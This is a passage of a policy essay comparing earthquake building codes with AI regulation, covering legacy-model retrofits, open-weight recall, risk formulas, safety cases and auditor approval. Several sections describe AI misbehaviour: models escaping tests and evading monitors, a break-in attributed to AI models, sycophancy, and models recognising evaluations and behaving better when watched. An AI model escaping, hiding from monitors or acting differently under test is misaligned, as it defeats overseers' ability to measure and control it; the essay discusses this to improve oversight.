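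Ministers made some of these trade-offs knowingly. In the June 2026 Cabinet paper *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill*, the Minister for Building and Construction noted that the bill did not require owners of two-storey masonry buildings to secure walls that rise above a neighbour's roof. Such walls killed three people in Christchurch in 2011. The minister left this gap in place because requiring the work would have made it impossible to cut these owners' costs by 80 per cent, as Cabinet had expected. After submissions, the minister also proposed letting councils add dangerous buildings they had missed to the list, which the original bill would have permanently prevented. Councils had missed about 20, such as brick buildings covered in stucco.

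Fairness to owners who acted early is another problem. DLA Piper's *A first look at the earthquake-prone building regime reform* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the bill offered nothing to owners who had paid for work that the new rules would not require. The bill also left doubt about leases and other contracts that refer to %NBS. NZSEE warned that owners in Dunedin may now delay, hoping the rules will ease again. California's hospitals and the owners of concrete buildings in Los Angeles have had similar reasons to wait.

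Dropping low-risk buildings was sensible. The reform is weaker where it stops councils from acting on new evidence. As introduced, the bill barred councils from listing any building completed after July 2027 and from relisting any building that they had cleared or its owner had strengthened. The CTV building, whose defective design the council had approved, was only 25 years old when it collapsed. A time limit would protect owners while letting councils act on new evidence later. Berkeley, for example, promised owners that it would not class strengthened buildings as hazardous again for 15 years.

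### AI models already in use

What a developer can do about an older AI model depends on who runs it.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can add filters and monitoring, limit risky functions to customers it has checked, or switch the model off. A retrofit can reach every user within hours. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

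Withdrawing a model is hard because people come to depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days after they complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Developers usually give business customers weeks or months of notice, which is reasonable for an ordinary retirement but too slow for a dangerous flaw. Their contracts should allow them to restrict a model immediately in an emergency.

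An unchanged model can also become less safe over time, much as a building's %NBS falls when *Z* rises. Attackers find new ways past its safeguards, and programmers build tools that let it do more. The argument for freezing the test is much weaker for AI than for New Zealand's buildings, because the developer of a hosted model can change a filter in a day, while an owner may strengthen a building once in 50 years. A grace period of a few weeks or months would give developers enough certainty. After that, an old model should have to pass the current test.

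A second group of models sits inside customers' products. A company that makes software for clinics may build it around one fixed version of a model, because an update could change answers that its staff have checked. If the developer hosts that version, the developer can still shut it down, but the clinics' software may stop working. If the customer runs its own copy on a private server or on people's phones, the developer may have no way to update that copy or shut it down. A retrofit then requires a list of who uses which version, a contract that obliges customers to install urgent updates, and a replacement those customers have already tested. Los Angeles had trouble keeping accurate records of 12,000 buildings, which are easier to track than copies of a model, so developers should expect errors in their lists too.

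The EU's AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into compliance if they put it on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Newer models had to comply from the start. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, developers do not have to retrain an old model to correct past actions if that is impossible. If they cannot recover information about its training data without disproportionate effort, they must disclose and justify the gap.

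The Act treats high-risk uses more leniently. A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under the Digital Omnibus package, the cut-off moves with the start of the duties, so a delay also exempts systems companies launch in the meantime.

The fixed deadline for general-purpose models is better than a rule that applies only after a significant change. Such a rule has the same weakness as Seattle's rule, and it gives providers of old systems a reason not to improve them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting changes that only make a system safer.

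### When nobody can recall the model

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the model is open-weight, thousands of copies can keep running even after the developer complies. People who have downloaded the model can ignore updates and remove its safeguards with a little more training.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive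 infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

The warning is about models inside the products of law-abiding companies, which could replace them at some expense. It is a good reason to keep an inventory of those models now and to design products so that the model is easy to swap. But a ban would not remove copies that criminals have, and American open-weight models would be just as impossible to recall.

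There is little time to prepare. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). OpenAI released Astra, which has a Critical level of hacking ability, on 3 September. If Epoch's gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability by about March or April 2027.

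Once a dangerous model is in circulation, the remaining defences are outside it. Software companies can use the months before its release to find and repair flaws it could exploit, and developers of stronger hosted models can help by giving defenders access first. Some misuse also requires something a model can't supply. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still need genetic material, so companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request. Cloud companies can refuse to run a model they know to be dangerous, and websites can stop distributing it, but these two steps mainly deter casual users, because a determined user can keep a private copy.

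Developers can do more before release. They should test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. They can also leave dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's data. The filtered model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge, though it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method is also less suited to preventing hacking, because a model that writes software well already has many of the skills needed.

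Developers can therefore no longer treat an open-weight model as a legacy system to retrofit once they have released it, and everyone else has to treat it as part of the hazard that their own systems must withstand.

### Which systems should come first?

The retrofit programmes rank buildings differently. Los Angeles sent its first orders to the owners of wooden blocks with at least 16 homes, Japan prioritises large public buildings and evacuation routes, and New Zealand's reform concentrates on heavy buildings that could fall on people. These programmes mostly consider how severe a failure would be, how many people are exposed, how much the change would cost, and how long the system will remain in use.

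A simple formula combines them:

priority = (expected harm per year × share that the fix prevents × years left in use) / cost

Expected harm per year depends on the chance of a failure, its severity and the number of people exposed. The table applies the formula to two imaginary AI systems, with harm and cost in the same arbitrary units.

| Change | Expected harm per year | Share prevented | Years left | Cost | Priority |
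|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an old model in clinic software | 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cut off the same model's access to other systems | 20 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Replace an old coding model | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The clinic model is more dangerous each year, but replacing it ranks last because it will soon be retired anyway. Restricting it ranks first because it is cheap and prevents almost as much harm as replacement would. Some cities use the same idea for buildings. Los Angeles gave owners of masonry buildings more time for the full retrofit if they anchored the walls within a year. West Hollywood requires owners of older concrete buildings to fix the major defects within 10 years and the rest within 20.

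The formula works badly for rare disasters. The collapse of the CTV building caused most of the deaths in the Christchurch earthquake, and an average over many buildings can hide a single building that dangerous. For AI, a small error in a tiny probability could move a model that might help cause mass deaths from the top of the list to the bottom. Regulators should set a severity threshold above which developers must act, regardless of the formula's result.

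It is also easy to underestimate how long a system will remain in use. The period ends when the last important user stops, which may be long after the developer ends support and may never happen with an open-weight model. Developers also have a reason to promise early retirement to avoid an expensive fix, and then to postpone the retirement, as California's hospitals did with their deadlines. A regulator could accept a planned retirement instead of a retrofit on condition that the model automatically loses its riskiest functions if it isn't retired on time.

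## Should a standard prescribe methods or set performance targets?

New Zealand's 2026 reform replaced a calculated rating for old buildings with lists of required work. For new buildings, the country's Building Code specifies how they must perform. Prescribing methods and setting performance targets have both failed badly. Prescribed methods are easy to check, but they can keep a bad method in use, such as the steel joint that cracked in the Northridge earthquake. Performance targets leave room for better methods, but they work only if someone can predict whether a design will succeed and someone else can spot a bad prediction. Earthquake engineers have worked on those predictions since the 1970s, but AI developers have barely started, which limits how far an AI standard can rely on performance targets.

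### How performance-based design works

A performance objective pairs a level of shaking with the condition the building should be in afterwards. Suppose the owner of a planned office block wants to reopen it within 30 days of shaking with a 475-year return period. The engineer first reads the strength of that shaking from the site's hazard curve. A computer model of the frame then predicts that each floor will shift by 1 per cent of the storey height relative to the one below. In laboratory tests, 20 per cent of the chosen facade panels needed replacing after that much movement, so the engineer expects to replace 40 of the building's 200 panels. At one panel a day, repairs would take 40 days, ten more than the objective allows. The engineer can stiffen the frame, choose more flexible panels or persuade the owner to accept a longer closure before repeating the calculation.

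California's structural engineers set out a menu of such objectives in a 1995 report called Vision 2000.

| Chance of stronger shaking | Ordinary building | Hospital or other essential building |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in 30 years (about every 43 years) | Fully operational | Fully operational |
| 50% in 50 years (about every 72 years) | Operational, with light damage | Fully operational |
| 10% in 50 years (about every 475 years) | Life safe, with heavy damage possible | Operational, with light damage |
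| 10% in 100 years (about every 950 years) | Near collapse, but standing | Life safe, with heavy damage possible |

Engineers took up the idea quickly. *FEMA P58* (Hamburger, Rojahn and colleagues, 2012) describes how they applied FEMA's 1997 retrofit guidelines to new buildings as well, including some very tall ones. But nobody knew how reliable the results were. Some engineers thought the method was cautious, while others feared lawsuits if a building failed to perform as promised. Investors, insurers and lenders complained that they could not tell from labels such as "life safety" how many people might die, what repairs would cost or how long a building would stay closed.

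FEMA paid for a ten-year project to answer those questions, and the resulting method, FEMA P-58, came out in 2012. The engineer lists everything that shaking could damage, using data on more than 700 types of building component. A concrete wall, for example, has three states of damage: cracks that can be filled with epoxy, broken concrete that must be recast, and buckled steel that means replacing the wall. For each state, the data include how much movement tends to cause it, how uncertain that figure is, and the likely cost. A computer then simulates the same earthquake many times, varying the damage to each component, and produces a range of deaths, injuries, repair costs and repair times. To estimate the risk over many years, the engineer repeats this for eight levels of shaking and weights each result by how often that level occurs.

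Some of these predictions are still weak. Hamburger and colleagues call estimates of how far a building will lean after an earthquake "highly unreliable", and the method lets engineers use their judgement to estimate the chance of collapse. But researchers can check the method's predictions against real damage, and Cremen and Baker (2019) developed a way to do so component by component.

The detailed rules under the 1998 amendment to Japan's Building Standard Law took effect in 2000 and set two performance objectives, limiting damage and protecting life, at two levels of shaking, according to Midorikawa, Okawa and colleagues (2004), in *Performance-Based Seismic Design Provisions Newly Introduced to the Building Standard Law*. The 1981 code had similar aims, but engineers can now use any material or type of structure, including buildings on flexible bearings that isolate them from the ground.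 They must be able to define the material's properties and estimate how the structure will behave, according to Kuramoto (2006), in *Seismic Design Codes for Buildings in Japan*. Designers who prefer the older methods can still use them.

### Calculating the chance of collapse

The American standard, ASCE 7, sets a numerical target for collapse, the worst failure. Its 2010 edition introduced maps designed to give a building a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, according to *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015).

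For most of the country, earlier maps showed the shaking that had a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, known as the maximum considered shaking. This made the hazard equal from place to place, but the risk of collapse still varied. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) explain why in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*. The level of shaking at which a building collapses is uncertain, because workmanship varies and two earthquakes of equal strength can shake it in different patterns. Engineers describe this uncertainty with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of collapse at each level of shaking. Luco and colleagues estimated that a building designed to the code has a 10 per cent chance of collapse at the maximum considered shaking.

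An analyst calculates the risk of collapse by multiplying how often each level of shaking occurs by the chance that it brings the building down, then adding up the results. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical site where shaking twice as strong is four times as rare. The collapse probabilities are rounded from a curve like the one Luco and colleagues used.

| Shaking, as a multiple of the maximum considered | Events per 100,000 years | Chance of collapse | Collapses per 100,000 years |
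|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 480 | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 120 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 1 to 2 | 30 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 7.5 | 50% | 3.8 |
| Above 4 | 2.5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 19 |

The yearly rate is 0.00019, so the chance of collapse in 50 years is:

1 − e^(−50 × 0.00019) = 0.9%

Nearly two fifths of this risk comes from shaking weaker than the maximum considered level, which is why the old maps left risk uneven from site to site. Suppose a second site has the same maximum considered shaking, but shaking twice as strong is eight times as rare there. A building there would have met the same rule as the first, but weaker shaking is more common, so the same five rows add up to 32 collapses per 100,000 years, or 1.6 per cent in 50 years.

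Luco and colleagues found such a difference between a site near San Francisco, with a 1.1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, and one near Memphis, with 0.7 per cent. To bring both to 1 per cent, the mapped shaking had to rise by 4 per cent near San Francisco and fall by 19 per cent near Memphis. They chose 1 per cent mainly because it was close to the average that existing rules produced in the western states, and partly because it was a round number. Like the older 10 per cent figure for shaking, this target reflects past practice more than any public decision about acceptable risk.

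The estimated risk depends heavily on the fragility curve. If the true chance of collapse at the maximum considered shaking were 20 per cent instead of 10, the risk at the first site would double to about 1.9 per cent. According to the 2015 paper, a single generic curve may understate the risk where earthquakes differ from those used to develop it.

### Why set targets?

The strongest argument for performance targets is that they can stay the same when methods change. If engineers discover that a type of joint is brittle, they can stop using it without changing the rule that a building must stay standing. They can also adopt something better without waiting for a committee to add it to the standard.

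A target also makes the accepted risk explicit, so critics can work out where a code falls short of it. Near well-known faults, the American maps cap the design shaking at what a typical large earthquake on the fault would produce. USGS's *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) reports that the caps leave some places, mainly in coastal California, at higher risk than others. *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses* (Cook, Liel and colleagues, 2019) reports that design values at the capped sites studied were up to 30 per cent below the risk-based ones, which raised expected losses by up to 40 per cent. Risks were uneven under the old maps too, but without a stated target it was harder to say which places had too little protection.

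Performance targets, however, require competent reviewers, because a prediction is much harder to check than a dimension on a drawing. In 2005, the Japanese government revealed that an architect, Hidetsugu Aneha, had falsified earthquake calculations for dozens of buildings. Private inspection firms, which the 1998 amendment had allowed to approve designs, had passed many of them, and so had some local governments. The calculations followed a conventional method, so this was not a failure of performance-based design. But reviewers who miss false numbers in a familiar calculation are unlikely to catch subtle errors in a new one. From 2007, Japan required a second expert check for larger buildings.

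### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure of a performance-based code happened in New Zealand. The Building Act of 1991 replaced local prescriptive rules with national performance requirements. One required walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage.

In the 1990s, many builders put up houses with smooth plaster-like cladding, flat roofs and no eaves. They fixed the cladding directly to the frame and relied on sealant and paint to keep the rain out. When water got in around a window or through a crack, it couldn't drain away because there was no gap behind the cladding. The timber stayed wet and rotted, often for years before anyone noticed.

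In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers put the most likely number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. That cost is more than the government expects to save with its 2026 earthquake reform.

The code's requirement was reasonable, but it gave reviewers no number to check and no agreed way to test a wall. Councils and private certifiers approved new claddings on weak evidence, sometimes little more than the manufacturer's claims. The certifiers also competed for builders' business, so a strict one risked losing customers.

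Prescription also contributed to the failure. In 1998 officials accepted untreated pine framing as part of an approved method. Treated timber would have resisted rot for longer, so leaks would have done less damage. A fully prescriptive code could have contained the same mistake, and builders would then have had to follow it or ask for an exemption. But it would probably have slowed the spread of the new claddings, because someone would have had to approve each system before builders used it widely.

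The government kept the performance requirements but added much more detail on how to meet them. Designers now score a house for features that let in rain, and those who use the official method must leave a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier walls. The government also brought back treated timber, introduced licences for builders and designers, and ended the private certifiers' role in its old form. These changes suggest that the original code could not safely give designers so much freedom without better evidence and reviewers.

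### Should codes require buildings to stay usable?

Performance targets can leave out important outcomes. Ordinary American buildings, for example, have no target for staying usable after an earthquake. Lucy Jones, a seismologist who objects to "disposable buildings", argued for one in a 2023 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *If you think the earthquake damage you see in Turkey can’t happen*. Under her proposed target, called functional recovery, owners could repair and reopen a building within an acceptable time. She writes that only one modern building collapsed in Christchurch in February 2011, but owners had to demolish 1,800 buildings that were beyond repair.

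USGS's HayWired scenario estimates what a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault would do to the San Francisco Bay region. STRUCTURE's *Is Seismic Design by U.S. Codes and Standards Deficient?* reports that, even if every building met the current code, 0.4 per cent could collapse, 5 per cent could be unsafe to occupy and 19 per cent could have restricted use. With a stricter code, 95 per cent of the population could stay in their homes and workplaces, for what the study calls a small percentage increase in cost.

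The engineer S. K. Ghosh, who wrote the article, warns against taking these figures literally, because they depend on many assumptions. Ghosh also doubts Jones's earlier estimate that 50 per cent more strength would cost only 1 per cent more. Extra strength in the frame does not protect lifts, pipes and ceilings, and damage to these alone can close a building. The national standard already sets design forces 50 per cent higher for hospitals, yet California's hospital regulator found it necessary to make dozens of significant changes to the rules.

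Jones replies that most estimates put the extra cost of functional recovery at about 1 per cent, and cites Casa Adelante, an affordable housing block in San Francisco that met the standard at almost no extra cost. One building is weak evidence, since owners who volunteer may have designs that are easy to adapt.

Political progress has been slow. In 2018 California's governor vetoed a bill to create a group to study the idea, arguing that a federal agency was already developing such a standard. According to Ghosh, the agency had only been asked to plan the research. Ghosh thinks functional recovery may already be achievable for an ordinary design-level earthquake, but would prefer that national committees, not a state legislature, write the rule.

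California could start by requiring designers of large buildings to publish estimates of reoccupancy and recovery times after an earthquake. The Applied Technology Council's *FEMA P-58, Development of Next Generation Performance-Based Seismic Design Procedures* describes work to add these estimates to its method. Publishing them would let buyers and tenants compare buildings, and lawmakers would learn what a mandatory limit on those times would cost.

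### Four kinds of AI rule

AI rules mix prescription and targets too. They take four main forms, and the EU code of practice uses all of them.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | Where it appears | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed safeguard | A specific measure, such as monitoring | OpenAI's compulsory monitoring; the EU code's security measures | The measure stops working but stays in force |
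| Capability threshold | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability | OpenAI's High and Critical levels; the EU code's risk tiers | Tests underestimate the model, or the rule does not say how strong the safeguards must be |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough | OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for training runs; in part, the EU code's model reports | The argument looks complete but depends on a false assumption |
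| Process rule | A procedure for finding, assessing and managing risks | SB 53; most of the EU code | The company follows the procedure and reaches a bad decision |

A capability threshold sorts models by the danger they pose, much as a hazard map sorts sites by expected shaking. It resembles a performance target but doesn't specify what safeguards must achieve for models above the threshold. The standard still has to specify this, and that part is usually vague.

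A safety case comes closest to performance-based design. Regulators in Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries have long required operators to submit one. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose a developer claims that testing a hacking model will not harm anyone outside the company. The case might estimate that the model escapes in 1 of every 100 tests, that monitors miss 10 per cent of escapes, and that staff react too late to 20 per cent of those the monitors catch. The chance of an uncontrolled escape is then:

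0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.0028 per test

A reviewer can now challenge each number. The most doubtful is the 10 per cent of escapes that monitors are assumed to miss, because a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors missed 60 per cent, the result would be 0.01 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20), or 0.0068, more than twice as high. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a safety case would have required OpenAI to explain why it was safe to run the tests without monitoring. The explanation would have relied on OpenAI's low estimate of the model's ability, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if that estimate was wrong.

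But a developer can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Before the Northridge earthquake, engineers had trusted welded steel frames for much the same reason.

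Process rules require the least prediction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, so later rules can draw on that evidence. This is a sensible way to begin, but the danger is that companies follow the procedure instead of thinking about the risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

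### California's plan to approve the reviewers

SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026, is meant to provide the kind of reviewers that New Zealand lacked. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

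The law sets no safety target and prescribes no safeguards. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, shows that each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's criteria is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one earlier version of the bill went further and would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the other side proved otherwise. Lawmakers were right to drop this. Developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as New Zealand's builders could, and an injured person would have had to prove that a certified developer had not taken reasonable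 care. But dropping the protection also gave developers less reason to volunteer for certification.

A later version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, a legal minimum and a more demanding one. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for every use of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That was a fair objection to the commission, but without a common standard, two organisations can assess the same model with different tests and reach different conclusions, and a court will have no official way to choose between them.

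It is also difficult to keep assessors independent. A developer can pay for its own assessment at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but it can still choose a different organisation next time. Even a non-profit may need help from the company it is examining. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. One of the tools was a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. An investigator that cannot afford the work without the company's help has less freedom to continue if the company objects, though this does not show that METR's findings were biased.

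Industry groups had earlier called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. If they were right, making audits compulsory immediately could produce many poor ones. Illinois's legislature took that risk in 2026 by passing a bill that requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own procedures, which is easier to verify than whether a model is safe.

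### From test results to a probability of harm

An AI equivalent of the 1 per cent collapse target would need a way to calculate the probability of harm from test results, and no method is generally accepted. Engineers assessing a building have a century of earthquake records and physical tests of its parts. To estimate the risk of an AI model being misused, an analyst would need to know how many people will attempt a particular attack, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how often the model's help will let them succeed where they would otherwise have failed.

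Suppose experts expect 10 to 1,000 serious attempts a year, and think that 0.1 to 5 per cent will get past the safeguards and that the model's help will be decisive in 1 to 50 per cent of those. Multiplying the low figures gives one success in 10,000 years, while the high figures give 25 a year. The true uncertainty is probably narrower, since all three figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a standard could not set a limit from a range anywhere near this wide.

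More testing helps with only part of the problem. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar runs. If customers run it 10 million times a year, they could still see up to about 30,000 cases of misbehaviour. This estimate also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

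AI models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks, and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly. In their tests, the rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness caused some of the improvement. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In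 about 13 per cent of conversations in an automated audit, the model remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

A calculation shows how much this could distort a target. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it does not identify as tests, and never in those it does. If it detects 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the rate in real use. If a later version detects 99 per cent, they will measure 0.01 per cent. The model would appear 20 times safer, although its behaviour in real use had not changed. A standard that set a maximum rate of misbehaviour in tests would therefore reward developers whose models became better at detecting tests.

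Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and by monitoring real use. They can also set targets for things that don't depend on the model's honesty. For example, a company can measure how quickly staff detect and stop an escape by staging one with a scripted program, without warning the staff on duty. An outsider could use the same method to test OpenAI's 35-second cut-off and its 30-minute limit for dealing with an alert. Staged escapes are probably easier to detect than real ones, so the measured times would be a best case.

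### A mixed rule

Since AI developers can measure some results but not the most important one, the best available approach is to prescribe minimum safeguards and let a developer replace one if it can show that the alternative is at least as safe. Building codes already allow this for steel connections in the United States and through "alternative solutions" in New Zealand. The EU code of practice similarly lists security measures to protect models from theft, and a company that departs from one must use another that achieves the same objective.

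The main advantage of equivalence is that it only requires a comparison. Testers can find out which of two filters stops more attacks without knowing how many attackers exist. Suppose the prescribed filter stops 95 per cent of attacks, and a developer wants to show that its own is no more than two percentage points worse. If the two are equally good, testers would need about 1,500 attacks on each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this with 95 per cent confidence. That many tests would be impractical for full-size steel joints, but testers can automate attacks on an AI filter. The attacks would need to be varied, since 1,500 versions of the same trick provide little more evidence than one.

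Comparing two sets of safeguards using the same model and the same tests also reduces the effect of the model recognizing that it is being tested, because that recognition should affect both results in roughly the same way. It could still hide a difference between the safeguards if the model behaves so well in tests that neither set has anything to catch, so testers should include some runs with a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

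A standard should require every developer to keep records, report incidents and be able to stop a model, with no alternatives allowed, because reviewers depend on these safeguards to judge everything else. For other safeguards, the reviewer should publish each approved alternative with enough detail for other developers to use it freely, unlike the patented steel connections that followed the Northridge earthquake. If only the richest AI companies could afford to prove that an alternative is equivalent, allowing alternatives would mostly protect their lead.

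A mixed rule can still fail if the prescribed minimum is bad, as untreated pine was in New Zealand, because alternatives then only have to match a poor method. The minimum therefore needs regular testing too. Approval of an alternative should cover only the models used in the comparison, because a filter that matches the prescribed one against today's attackers may do worse once attackers use a stronger model.

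## Where does the comparison between earthquakes and AI break down?

Earthquakes do not change when engineers revise a building code, but attackers change their methods when AI developers add safeguards, and an AI model may behave differently once it can tell what its monitors look for. This difference is one of several that weaken particular lessons from building codes.

### Hazards that adapt

Attackers respond to a fix by looking for another weakness, whereas replacing the joint that failed at Northridge had no effect on later earthquakes. Suppose a filter stops 999 of 1,000 kinds of attack. If attacks arrived at random, one in 1,000 would get through. An attacker who tries each kind in turn will find the one that works after about 500 attempts on average, and can then use it every time.

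The lesson that it is enough to replace the part that failed is weaker for AI. If a developer blocks one route to harm, that type of incident may disappear while the total number of incidents stays the same. The case for publishing everything is also weaker, because the details of a filter can help people get round it, whereas engineers lost nothing by publishing the design of an approved joint.

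Builders and building owners adapt to building codes, even though earthquakes don't. New Zealand's builders could choose lenient certifiers, and California's hospitals had reason to wait for deadline extensions. The lessons about inspection and incentives therefore apply to AI better than the lessons about materials.

### One flaw in every copy

The faulty joint found after the Northridge earthquake was used in many buildings, but the earthquake shook only one region. A flaw in a widely used AI model is in every copy, and someone who learns to exploit it can do so everywhere on the same day.

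Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten clinics will fail, and almost certainly no more than 30. If all the clinics use the same model, and the only risk is a possible flaw that would affect every clinic, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will fail and a 1 per cent chance that they all will. The average is ten failures in both cases, but neighbouring clinics could take in the patients if ten clinics failed, and could not if all 1,000 did.

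A target for each building, such as a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, is therefore an incomplete template for AI standards, which also have to account for how much depends on a single model. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) recommended that operators of critical infrastructure track how their AI systems depend on one another. One of the industries it studied was banking, where standard-setters already single out banks whose failure could threaten the whole financial system.

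Developers can repair hosted models quickly, which reduces this risk and weakens the case for giving owners years to comply. But they can remove a safeguard as quickly as they added it, so a single inspection reveals less about an AI system than about a finished building.

### Short and private records

In many places, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. A few years of records on small tremors can therefore give a rough estimate of how often large earthquakes occur. Nobody has found a similar rule for AI incidents.

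Seismologists can also learn from operations that went well. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (Bommer, 2022) describes about 10,000 wells in certain shallow rock layers in western Canada that companies had hydraulically fractured, pumping in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Bommer and a colleague judged it extremely unlikely that any of these wells had caused an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more, although another team attributes a few to them. If each well had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the probability of seeing none would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent. If Bommer is right about the wells, the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 1,000.

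That calculation requires counting both the wells and the earthquakes. AI developers run their models far more than 10,000 times, but outsiders rarely know how many runs took place or how many went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry. This opacity makes the lesson from New Zealand's hazard model less applicable to AI, because scientists could build that model from shared data. Reporting laws can give outsiders access to private records, but building up a longer record will still take time.

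### When people cause the earthquakes

The most important difference is that AI developers create the hazard that their safeguards must contain. A building code can change only the building, not the shaking. When the hazard from AI grows, a developer can delay a training run or hold back a model as well as strengthen its safeguards.

Some earthquakes resemble AI incidents in that people cause them. When companies pump fluid underground, the pressure can spread to old faults and let them slip. Oil wells in Oklahoma bring up large amounts of salty water, which companies dispose of by injecting it into a deep rock layer. Until 2008 the state had about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more. In 2015 it had 901 (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *Oklahoma’s coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity*).

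Regulators were slow to respond. A magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck near the town of Prague in November 2011, and in 2013 researchers published evidence linking it to injection. The first broad order, in March 2015, required the operators of 347 wells either to document how far each well was from the hard basement rock below, where most of the earthquakes started, or to plug the bottom of the well with cement. The regulator also made operators report their daily injection rates every week, which gave everyone involved much better data.

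In February 2016 the regulator ordered a 40 per cent cut in injection across 245 wells, including some with no serious earthquakes nearby (Hermes, 2016, *OCC Takes Largest Action To Reduce Waste Water Production*). Including those wells was sensible because injection can have effects far from the well. Three days before the order, a magnitude 5.1 earthquake had struck more than 20 kilometres from the wells that researchers later linked to it. But three of the four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2009 and 2021 came in 2016, after the first orders. The largest, a magnitude 5.8, struck that September.

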